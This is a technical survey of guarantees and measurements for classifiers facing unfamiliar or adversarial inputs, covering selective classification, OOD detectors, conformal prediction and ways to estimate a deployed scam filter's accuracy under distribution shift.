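Nobody can collect examples of every kind of request that a guardrail will meet, or of every future malware family. When an input is unfamiliar, a selective classifier can decline to answer and leave the case to a person or, in a cascade, to a larger model. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond Perturbations* that such a classifier can keep its errors rare even when an adversary chooses the test inputs without any restriction, a case that robust accuracy doesn't cover.

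### Errors and refusals

The learner receives $n$ training inputs from $P$, with labels from an unknown function $f$, and $n$ test inputs from $Q$ without labels. $Q$ can be any distribution, but $f$ stays the same and belongs to a known class of classifiers $C$. The learner returns a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which it will answer. Goldwasser and colleagues bound two probabilities:

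$$\mathrm{err}_Q=\Pr_{x\sim Q}[x\in S \text{ and } h(x)\ne f(x)],\qquad \mathrm{ref}_P=\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S].$$

The error rate is the share of test inputs that receive a wrong answer. The refusal rate, $\mathrm{ref}_P$, is the share of inputs from the training distribution that the classifier refuses. A classifier that refused everything would make no errors, but its $\mathrm{ref}_P$ would be 100%.

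The bounds depend on the VC dimension $d$ of $C$, which is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in $C$ can label in every possible way. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner achieves $\mathrm{err}_Q\le 2\varepsilon$ and $\mathrm{ref}_P\le\varepsilon$, where

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

Classifiers that compare a single number with a threshold have $d=1$. For these, with $\delta=0.01$ and a million inputs of each kind, the theorem guarantees at most 2.2% errors and 1.1% refusals. With ten thousand inputs of each kind, the limits are 19% and 9.5%.

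### Searching for disagreement

The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train $h$ on the labelled examples.
2. Search $C$ for a classifier $c$ that agrees with $h$ on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, refuse every input on which they disagree, including future ones, and return to step 2.
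4. Otherwise stop, and use $h$ to label everything that is left.

Suppose the true rule labels a number positive if it is above some threshold. The largest negative training example is 4, the smallest positive one is 6, and $h$ puts its threshold at 5. Of 100 test inputs, 20 lie between 4 and 5 and 10 lie between 5 and 6. Let $\varepsilon$ be 5%. A classifier with its threshold just above 4 fits the training data but disagrees with $h$ on the 20 inputs, so Rejectron refuses the region between 4 and 5. A classifier with its threshold at 6 disagrees on the other 10, so Rejectron refuses that region too. Every threshold that fits the training data agrees with $h$ on the remaining inputs, so every answer Rejectron gives is correct. If only three test inputs had fallen between 5 and 6, Rejectron would have answered on them and made at most three errors.

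The argument for the general case is similar. The true function $f$ agrees with $h$ on the training data, so it is among the classifiers searched. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining test inputs, the search would find at least that much disagreement and continue. Rejectron never rejects a training input, so it is unlikely to reject many new inputs from the same source.

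In the example, Rejectron would label 1,000 as positive, however far it is from the training data, because every threshold classifier that fits the data does the same. If $C$ instead contained intervals, which label a number positive only between two endpoints, the upper endpoint could lie anywhere beyond the largest positive example. Rejectron would then refuse numbers around 1,000 if enough test inputs fell there. Whether an input counts as unfamiliar therefore depends on what the developer assumes about the true rule, and can't be determined from its distance to the training data alone.

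### What the guarantee costs

Rejectron needs the unlabelled test inputs to determine which ones to refuse. If $S$ were fixed in advance, an adversary could find one error inside it and repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this attack with handwritten letters. They found one misclassified image of each of eight letters, made 3,000 copies of each with a single pixel slightly changed, and mixed these with an equal number of ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain without access to test inputs, had an error rate of 77%, probably on the copies alone, since they were only half of the set. When capital letters, which were absent from its training data, replaced the copies, its error rate was 0.8%. A simple variant of Rejectron, which trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, made few errors and refused few ordinary letters in both tests.

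Many services can't wait for a batch of test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the algorithm daily on images that a filter has already classified, so people can inspect the ones it refuses. This would detect a large number of copies only after some had got through.

The class $C$ must also be limited. With a million examples, the theorem gives no meaningful bound on errors once the VC dimension $d$ passes about 2,000, and modern networks have a far larger VC dimension. If even the best classifier in $C$ is wrong on 1% of both training and test inputs, no method can guarantee that errors and refusals both stay below 3.5%. The theorem also does not cover concept shift.

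Step 2 needs an oracle, a procedure that finds the classifier in $C$ with the fewest errors on any given dataset. For many simple classes this problem is NP-hard, so an efficient procedure is unlikely to exist. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) showed that a weaker oracle, which handles noise in only one of the two labels, is enough, and proved that no oracle weaker than that is sufficient.

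Finally, the theorem doesn't limit refusals on the test inputs themselves. Their share is at most

$$\mathrm{ref}_P+\lVert P-Q\rVert_{TV},$$

where the last term, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If half of the test inputs are ordinary and the other half are unlike anything in $P$, the classifier in the million-example case may refuse up to 51%. If all of them are unlike $P$, it may refuse everything. An adversary who can't cause errors might still overwhelm the people who handle the refusals. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using the method where a group of people is missing from the training data, because the refusals would then fall mostly on that group.

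### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for a guarantee that doesn't need a computationally demanding oracle. Their learner either returns a classifier with a low error rate on the test distribution or rejects the whole test set. It must accept when the training and test inputs have the same distribution, which rules out always rejecting.

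One of their methods compares moments, the averages of products of up to $k$ features. If any moment of the test inputs differs too much from the same moment of the training distribution, the learner rejects the test inputs. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses its sign as the label. This works when polynomials of degree $k$ can closely bound the true function from above and below. The test inputs can follow any distribution, but the training inputs must follow a convenient one, such as a Gaussian.

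The moment test can be far too strict. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and test inputs between 0 and 1. Every test input is familiar, but a moment test would reject them all because their average is 0.5 instead of 0. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) replaced the test with one that only checks whether certain averages are much larger on the test inputs than on the training distribution. When one is, the algorithm removes the inputs responsible and checks again. This tolerates moderate shifts and gave the first efficient algorithms for refusing individual inputs, again for convenient training distributions. *Iterative Chow Filtering* made the filtering much faster for several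 classes of classifier by taking the predicted labels into account.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, without assumptions about the training distribution, an efficient algorithm for rejecting whole test sets yields one for refusing individual inputs, and vice versa, although the first task sounds easier. If a learner rejects a test set, it has found some difference between the training and test inputs, however slight. Their method uses such differences to divide the inputs into regions, until the learner accepts each region or the region contains almost entirely training inputs or almost entirely test inputs. It then refuses the regions dominated by test inputs.

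Under standard assumptions, refusing individual inputs is intractable even for linear classifiers, so by the same equivalence, rejecting whole test sets is intractable too. Assumptions about the training data are therefore unavoidable unless the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses. Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that such requests are enough for linear classifiers.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) extended the guarantees to networks with one hidden layer. When labels are noisy, the standard guarantee allows three times the error of the best classifier in the class, even without shift, so if the best classifier has 5% error, the guarantee allows 15%. A new criterion in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) lowers that to 10%. These results are still far from covering deep networks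 trained on photographs or emails, whose distributions nobody can write down.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Practical OOD detectors have no such guarantees. They give each input a score and reject it if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. The score can be based on the classifier's confidence, the input's distance to training examples in an embedding, or how the output changes when the input is altered slightly.

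Low confidence alone doesn't show that an input is unfamiliar. Suppose two networks trained on the same data each give a digit a 50% chance of being a 1 and a 50% chance of being a 7. The digit is ambiguous, and more data wouldn't help. If one network is certain of a 1 and the other of a 7, the average is the same, but the disagreement suggests that the training data didn't determine the label. Gal and Smith separate the two cases by subtracting the networks' average uncertainty from the uncertainty of their average prediction. Like Rejectron, their method looks for disagreement among classifiers that fit the data, but it samples a few classifiers instead of searching for the largest disagreement. Such estimates can miss unfamiliar inputs. Valdenegro-Toro shows a network trained on handwritten digits that is almost certain about some pictures of clothing. Distance measures can also miss unfamiliar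 inputs, as with the dimmed digits whose embeddings looked close to the training data.

Attacks make these detectors much worse. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, distinguish attacks that make an unfamiliar input look familiar from attacks that make a familiar one look unfamiliar. They found that some detectors resist only one of the two kinds. *RODEO* (2025) reports an extreme case of a detector whose average score fell from 86.5% on unattacked data to 0.3% under attack. The paper's own detector, trained on attacked examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, scored 83.7% on unattacked data and 63.5% under attack.

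Making a classifier robust doesn't make its detection of unfamiliar inputs robust. *HALO* (2025) illustrates this with two classes and two groups of outliers in a plane, where a perfectly robust classifier and detector exist. The example suggests that the model must train on attacked outliers as well as attacked examples of the two classes. But a developer who can supply representative outliers has already solved part of the coverage problem.

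Other defences leave the trained network unchanged. Stoica and colleagues score many copies of an input, each with random noise added, then combine the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary, because the scores of unfamiliar inputs tend to be less stable. Under attack, the method's AUC was up to 40 points higher than that of earlier detectors. They tested it with attacks that follow gradients, but an adversary could also search by trial and error.

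*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals: the network's raw scores, how close the input is to a different label, and whether flipping or cropping the image changes the prediction. Gursoy and Mansard tested it on images attacked to fool the classifier, not the detector. Even so, several strong detectors were close to random guessing on at least one of the four networks, though which network varied between detectors. TriScore had the highest average AUC on all four, but the tests don't show how well it would do against an adversary who attacks all three signals at once.

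### Conformal prediction on altered network traffic

Conformal prediction works with any classifier, including a deep network. It returns a set of labels instead of one, and the set is guaranteed to contain the right label with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Researchers call this probability "coverage", but it is unrelated to the coverage of training data, so "inclusion rate" is clearer here.

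The method needs labelled examples that the classifier didn't train on. For each, it computes $1-p(y\mid x)$, where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives the right label. With 300 examples and a 95% target, it takes the 286th smallest of these values as a threshold $q$. For a new input, it returns

$$\{y : 1-p(y\mid x)\le q\}.$$

If the set is empty or contains more than one label, the system can pass the input to a person. The guarantee holds only if the new input comes from the same source as the 300 examples, and an adversary has an incentive to supply inputs that don't.

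In *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, Li (2026) tested this on language models trained to classify network traffic as normal or as one of several kinds of attack. Li randomly altered features that an attacker controls, such as the number of packets sent. The table shows one model's inclusion rates on the altered traffic, where the target was 95%.

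| Dataset | Threshold from clean traffic | Clean traffic, reweighted | Threshold from altered traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0% | 38.6% | 95.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 50.6% | 96.7% |

Reweighting, a standard correction for covariate shift, gives more weight to the clean examples most like the new traffic. It did poorly, probably because so few clean examples resembled the altered traffic that a handful received nearly all the weight. With larger alterations, its inclusion rate on RT-IoT2022 ranged from 16% to 73% across runs.

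Setting the threshold on traffic altered in the same way restored the guarantee, but the resulting sets of labels were not always useful. On CIC-IDS-2018, they contained an average of 4.2 of the five possible labels. On RT-IoT2022, the model ranked the right label first only 15% of the time, which is worse than random guessing and can't be fixed by changing the threshold. HIKARI-2021 was the only dataset where most sets contained a single label. The guarantee also held only on average, and for some rare kinds of attack the sets included the right label as little as 48% of the time. Setting a separate threshold for each label raised the worst rate on that dataset to 98%, but made the sets larger.

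The repaired guarantee covers random alterations but not ones an attacker selects. When an attacker tried 20 alterations of each input and kept the one that most reduced the model's probability for the right label, inclusion on CIC-IDS-2018 fell to about 87% for one model and 76–79% for another.

Li's other repair removes every feature that the attacker can change and any feature computed from those. On RT-IoT2022, models using all the features were over 99% accurate on clean traffic and at most 12% accurate under the same attack. With the restricted features, none of the attacks changed the model's input, so accuracy and inclusion stayed the same. Removing the features lowered accuracy on clean traffic by 7 to 14 points.

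This guarantee is exact only if the list of controllable features is right. One of the five remaining features is how long a connection lasts, which a real attacker could presumably change by pausing. A less restricted version, which removed only the directly controllable features, was 93.2% accurate under attack with one model, while the fully restricted version of that model was 85.7% accurate. For that model, the exact guarantee reduced accuracy more than the attack did, although a stronger attack might make better use of the features that the less restricted version keeps.

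## Measuring the gap between benchmark and deployment

For most deployed classifiers, developers have no guarantee about the error rate on new kinds of input, so they have to measure it. Suppose an online marketplace uses a classifier to block scam messages between buyers and sellers. The developers collected 30,000 messages, a tenth of them scams. They trained the classifier on 20,000 and kept the other 10,000, chosen at random, as a benchmark. The classifier mislabels 1% of the benchmark messages. The marketplace has since opened in Mexico, and screenshots of Spanish text have grown from 0.1% of messages to 10%.

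### Listing the combinations with too few examples

The developers can begin auditing the training data before launch. They record three attributes of each message and count the examples of every combination.

| Message | Old account | New account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, typed | 9,400 | 4,600 | 14,000 |
| English, screenshot | 1,955 | 25 | 1,980 |
| Spanish, typed | 2,500 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
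| Spanish, screenshot | 14 | 6 | 20 |

If 30 examples are enough, three of the eight full combinations have too few. With more attributes, the list of combinations with too few examples soon becomes too long to read. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, by Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, shortens it by keeping only maximal uncovered patterns, which are combinations that have too few examples but would have enough if any one attribute were dropped.

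The table contains two such combinations. The first is Spanish screenshots, with only 20 examples, although there are 4,020 Spanish messages and 2,000 screenshots overall. The second is English screenshots from new accounts, with 25 examples. Dropping any one of its three attributes raises the count to at least 31. Spanish screenshots from new accounts aren't listed separately because the first combination already includes them.

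The list is sensitive to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 30 to 32 changes the second entry to all screenshots from new accounts. Collecting 12 Spanish screenshots from new accounts would then bring every pair of attribute values up to the threshold, though some combinations of three would still fall short.

Real datasets have many such gaps. Asudeh and colleagues examined records of 6,889 people from an investigation of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They found 65 maximal uncovered patterns across sex, age, race and marital status, even with a threshold of only 10. One was widowed Hispanic people, who had just two records. A sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes had several thousand patterns at a threshold of 50. A domain expert therefore has to decide which gaps matter and remove impossible combinations.

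Combinatorial coverage, a measure from software testing, is the share of possible combinations of values that appear at least once. All 12 possible pairs appear in the marketplace data, so its two-way coverage is 100%. In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that one occurrence can be enough to expose a software bug but may not be enough to influence a trained model. If a pair needs 30 examples to count, coverage is 11 out of 12, or 92%. Weighted by current traffic, coverage is at most 90%, because the pair with too few examples makes up a tenth of all messages.

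A gap in the training data can cause errors, but it doesn't always. When Asudeh and colleagues removed all Hispanic women from the COMPAS training data, a decision tree was less than 50% accurate on them, while its overall accuracy stayed at 76%. That result comes from only 20 test cases. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues removed varying shares of a disadvantaged group, up to all of it, from the training data in seven datasets. They concluded that missing examples contribute less to discrimination than people usually assume, and that biased labels can matter much more. Counting the examples in each group wouldn't reveal such labels.

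A covered combination doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. At 15 degrees, the network was 96% accurate on images whose attribute combinations all appeared in training and 81% accurate on the rest. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%. The audit identified the harder images, but at 45 degrees the network also failed on about half of the covered ones. Two of the four attributes came from the digit's label, so this particular audit wouldn't work on unlabelled traffic.

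For images without useful attributes, developers can measure nearest-neighbour distance instead, although it missed the change in the dimmed digits. Whichever method they use, an audit is better for choosing what to test than for predicting accuracy.

### Reweighting the benchmark

The developers can estimate accuracy on current traffic by giving more weight to benchmark messages that have become more common. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) traces this method, importance weighting, to work by Shimodaira in 2000. Let $\ell_i$ be 1 if the classifier mislabels benchmark message $i$ and 0 otherwise. The estimated error rate is

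$$\hat e_Q=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{Q(x_i)}{P(x_i)}.$$

Only the group proportions have changed in the example, so each Spanish screenshot has a weight of $0.10/0.001=100$ and every other message a weight of $0.90/0.999$, or about 0.9. The unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate:

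$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{10{,}000^2}{108{,}108}\approx 925.$$

Even a margin of error based on 925 examples, about 0.6 points, is too optimistic, because the benchmark has only ten Spanish screenshots. If the classifier gets all ten right, the reweighted error rate is 0.9%, slightly better than on the original benchmark. But a classifier that mislabels 26% of Spanish screenshots would still get all ten right about 5% of the time, because $0.74^{10}\approx0.05$. The upper 95% confidence bound on its error rate for Spanish screenshots is therefore 26%, and the reweighted error rate could be as high as 3.5%.

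The evidence about missed scams is weaker still. If one of the ten screenshots is a scam and the classifier catches it, the upper bound on its miss rate for such scams, at 95% confidence, is 95%. The classifier would have to catch about 300 such scams without a miss to lower that bound to 1%. Collecting these scams directly is much easier than adding random screenshots to the benchmark until it contains enough of them.

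Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, warn that a few large weights can greatly increase the variance of an estimate. A common remedy is to cap the weights. In the example, a cap of 10 raises the effective sample size to about 9,100, but Spanish screenshots then count as 1.1% of traffic instead of 10%. The estimate becomes more stable mainly because it underweights the group the developers are worried about.

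If the benchmark contained no Spanish screenshots, there would be no examples to reweight, and the formula would return the error rate on everything else. If Spanish screenshots made up 10% of traffic and the error rate on the rest was 1%, total error could be anywhere between 0.9% and 10.9%. *Mandoline* (2021) computes weights from groups that the user defines, which avoids comparing every detail of the inputs. The result still depends on whether those groups capture what has changed.

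Importance weighting also assumes that the chance of each label, given the recorded input, has not changed. A fault in the data can break this assumption. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) simulates two changes in data from a music streaming service, where a classifier predicts which users will cancel. In one, users really became less active. In the other, a faulty database join recorded half of the users as inactive. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score. Optimal transport, the last method, matches new inputs to labelled ones and assumes that the shift did not change the correct labels.

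| Change | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Faulty join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting worked almost perfectly for the real change, but for the fault it was worse than doing nothing. Truly inactive users are likely to cancel, and weighting treated users wrongly recorded as inactive as if they were also likely to cancel. When both changes occurred together, assuming no change gave the best estimate. The marketplace could have the same problem if an update made its language detector label Spanish messages as English. Leest and colleagues recommend tracking faults in the data pipeline and reproducing them on labelled data before estimating accuracy. This generally improved their estimates.

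### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods use the classifier's confidence, and one of the simplest is average thresholded confidence (ATC). The classifier is right on 99% of benchmark messages, so the developers find the confidence level that 99% of those messages exceed. If only 97% of live messages exceed it, they estimate that accuracy has fallen to 97%.

In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested how closely 12 label-free measures followed a network's true accuracy across many altered versions of a dataset. ATC had an average $R^2$ of 0.89, but only 0.41 for one ImageNet network. The best measure, with an average of 0.98, was the nuclear norm, which is high when a network makes confident predictions spread across many classes.

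A high $R^2$ shows only that a measure rises and falls with accuracy. An estimate that was always ten points too high would still have an $R^2$ of 1. The developers would also need some labelled datasets with known shifts to turn the nuclear norm into an accuracy figure.

Deng and colleagues then used the measures to rank different networks on the same data. The rank correlation between ATC and true accuracy was 0.99 on ImageNetV2, but only 0.11 on Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals, where the nuclear norm reached 0.77. Measures that reward varied predictions also became unreliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. Scams are a ninth as common as legitimate messages in the marketplace, so the measure that did best overall may be a poor choice there. Average confidence was more reliable under such imbalance.

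Another approach compares several classifiers using the line that relates benchmark accuracy to accuracy on shifted data, on which effective robustness is based. Fitting this line normally requires labels for the shifted data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes how to estimate it instead from the rates at which pairs of classifiers agree, which can be measured without labels. When the two accuracies are strongly linearly correlated, these agreement rates tend to follow the same line.

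Suppose pairs that agree on 96% of the benchmark agree on 90% of live traffic, and pairs that agree on 98% of the benchmark agree on 94% of traffic. The line through these points is

$$\text{traffic}=2\times\text{benchmark}-102,$$

with both figures in percent. A classifier with 99% benchmark accuracy should then be about 96% accurate on traffic.

The error in estimating a network's accuracy without labels varies widely between datasets and types of corruption. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) reports average errors of 0.9 percentage points for CIFAR-10 images with added snow, 10.8 for those with random noise and 12.9 for Camelyon17. Adapting the networks to the unlabelled test images reduced the last two errors to 2.3 and 1.4 points. But those estimates apply to the adapted networks, so they help only a developer willing to deploy one.

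Agreement may also help estimate robust accuracy. *OODRobustBench* (Li et al.) measured how often pairs of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks agreed on attacked images. Agreement on the original images linearly predicted agreement on shifted ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.95 for one kind of noise. This is promising, but it covers only two shifts and doesn't show how accurate the resulting estimates of robust accuracy are. New types of attack often lack a linear relationship to use, since robustness to the training attack barely predicted robustness to some others.

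All of these methods have trouble with errors that look like correct answers. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that distribution shift amplifies a classifier's biases, so its own outputs are a poor guide to its accuracy. The paper adds a second, general-purpose model as a check, but models can share mistakes. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested language models on financial questions and found cases where a model gave the same wrong answer to every variant of a question, which makes the model look reliable because it is consistent.

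Adversaries make this problem worse. A scammer wants the classifier to be confident that a scam is legitimate. If the scam also fools the other classifiers, both confidence and agreement between classifiers go up, so a successful attack can raise the estimated accuracy. Label-free estimates are useful for early warning of ordinary shifts, but they don't protect against attackers who try to produce confident errors.

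### Worst groups, severities and attack effort

Reports of average accuracy should also give the accuracy of the worst group. The choice of groups matters because a classifier can do well on each attribute separately and badly on a combination. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) also raises this problem. Suppose the marketplace classifier mislabels 26% of Spanish screenshots and 1% of everything else. In the benchmark's proportions, its expected error rate is 1.1% for all Spanish messages and 1.3% for all screenshots, both too low to cause alarm.

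When developers test a classifier on many small groups, chance can make its accuracy on some groups look lower than it is. If a classifier is 95% accurate on each of 20 groups and the developers test 50 messages from each, there is a 54% chance that its measured accuracy will be 88% or lower on at least one group. Developers should report the number of examples and a confidence bound for every group, and use new messages to retest the group with the lowest measured accuracy.

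Testing at a single level of distribution shift can be as misleading as reporting a single average. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on clean and slightly noisy digits, then tested them at ten levels of noise. The table shows three training methods. For each, the researchers selected the networks that did best at level 4.

| Training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
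|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |

CAD was slightly ahead of Mixup at level 4 but more than ten points behind at level 6. A developer who tested only level 4 would probably choose the less accurate method for noisier images. The ranking also depends on the network. With ResNet-50, a much larger network, ordinary training was the most accurate of the three methods at all three levels, though its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 54.8%.

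The marketplace could test screenshots with five settings each for compression, blur, rotation and darkening, which gives 625 combinations. A covering array, a method described in *TestifAI* (2026), reduces this to 25 by requiring only that every pair of settings from two different effects occurs together at least once. These combinations can miss failures that need three particular settings at once, and covering every pair doesn't guarantee that the tests find many errors. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) therefore judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes as well as by its coverage.

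Developers should report how often attacks succeed at several levels of effort. Let $A(b)$ be the share of an attacker's goals achieved within the first $b$ attempts for each goal. For example, testers might receive 100 scams and try to get each one past the classifier, counting a rewritten message only if it would still work as a scam.

| Classifier | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
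| First | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Second | 1% | 8% | 40% |

The second classifier looks better after one attempt but is much easier for a persistent scammer to fool. If each attempt against the first classifier had an independent 2% chance of success, 87% of the scams would get through within 100 attempts. The first classifier's actual figure of 4% suggests that it is vulnerable to a few particular scams and resists the rest.

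The test report should give the testers' time, spending and knowledge of the classifier as well as the number of attempts. If the marketplace bans an account after one blocked scam, for example, 100 attempts require 100 accounts. AutoAttack provides a common standard for testing small changes to images, but it doesn't cover a scammer who rewrites the whole message. Results also depend on the testers' skill.

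If the classifier can refer messages to a person, it should use the same referral threshold in every test. *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) points out that researchers often set a new threshold for each collection of unfamiliar inputs, which a deployed system can't do. The usual measures of rejection also don't account for whether the classifier labels accepted inputs correctly. Spratling recommends testing ordinary, corrupted, adversarial and unknown-class inputs together.

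### Labelling a sample of live traffic

None of these tests replaces labels from actual traffic, and even a few labels can help. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a detector of alignment failures in AI systems had a median F1 score of 0.706 at its default threshold. Setting the threshold with ten labelled items from each benchmark raised the median to 0.793, while a correction that used no labels lowered it to 0.690 or less. But a fitted threshold made almost no difference on the benchmarks with validated labels.

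The simplest approach is to label a random sample. If the marketplace labels 1,000 live messages and finds ten errors, the classifier's estimated error rate is 1%, plus or minus about 0.6 points. The developers don't need to know what has changed since training, because any common new kind of message will appear in the sample. About 100 of the messages will be Spanish screenshots. If the classifier gets all of those right, the upper bound on its error rate for that group falls from 26% to 3%.

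Random sampling is much less useful for rare attacks. Suppose the marketplace handles a million messages a day and 100 of them are attacks that get through. A sample of 1,000 has only a 9.5% chance of containing one. The developers would have to label about 30,000 messages for a 95% chance of finding one. If they label 1,000 and find no attacks, there could still be as many as 3,000 a day.

That uncertainty can matter a great deal when deciding whether to pay for a more robust classifier. In Raff and colleagues' cost model, let $p$ be the share of messages that are attacks, $r$ the cost of a successful attack relative to an ordinary error, and $A$ the ordinary classifier's accuracy. Leaving out training costs, their assumptions imply that a robust classifier is worthwhile if it gives up less accuracy than

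$$z=\frac{rpA}{1-p+rp}.$$

With $A=0.99$ and $r=100$, the limit is 1 percentage point if 0.01% of messages are attacks, and 23 points if 0.3% are. A random sample of 1,000 messages with no attacks is compatible with both attack rates, and with a rate of zero.

Targeted sampling finds more attacks than random sampling for the same effort. Suppose 90 of the 100 daily attacks are among the 10,000 accepted messages that the classifier scored as most suspicious. Labelling 1,000 of those a day would find about nine attacks, whereas a random sample of the same size would find one every ten days on average. To estimate the overall attack rate, the developers have to weight each labelled message by the inverse of its chance of selection. The other ten attacks are among the 990,000 messages with lower scores, and targeted sampling would almost never find them. The most skilful scammers probably sent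 many of these.

User complaints and investigations of known fraud can reveal some of the remaining attacks. But labels may arrive late. Leest and colleagues give the example of fraud that is discovered only when a customer disputes a payment. A well-made scam can also fool the person labelling it. The developers also need to label some blocked messages, because a sample of accepted messages contains no false alarms. If they record the date of each message, they can later use the samples for time-ordered tests like those for malware detectors.

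### What each measure needs and misses

| Measure | What it needs | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage audit | Recorded attributes, a threshold and current traffic shares | Whether the classifier errs in a gap, or gaps in attributes nobody recorded |
| Importance weighting | A labelled benchmark and unlabelled traffic that overlap | Accuracy on inputs absent from the benchmark, or the effect of faulty data |
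| Confidence bound for a group | A random labelled sample from the group | Whether an adversary can find errors within the group |
| Estimate from confidence | The classifier's outputs and a labelled benchmark | Confident errors |
| Estimate from agreement | Several classifiers, a labelled benchmark and unlabelled traffic | Errors that the classifiers share |
| Worst-group accuracy | Enough labelled examples in every group | Failures in groups nobody defined |
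| Accuracy by severity | Labelled inputs altered by different amounts | The effect of other kinds of shift |
| Attack success by effort | Skilled testers, clear goals and a stated budget | Attacks the testers didn't think of |
| Random sample of live traffic | Timely and reliable labels | Rare attacks, or attacks that fool the labellers |
| Targeted sample of live traffic | Labels and known chances of selection | Attacks that look ordinary to the selection method |
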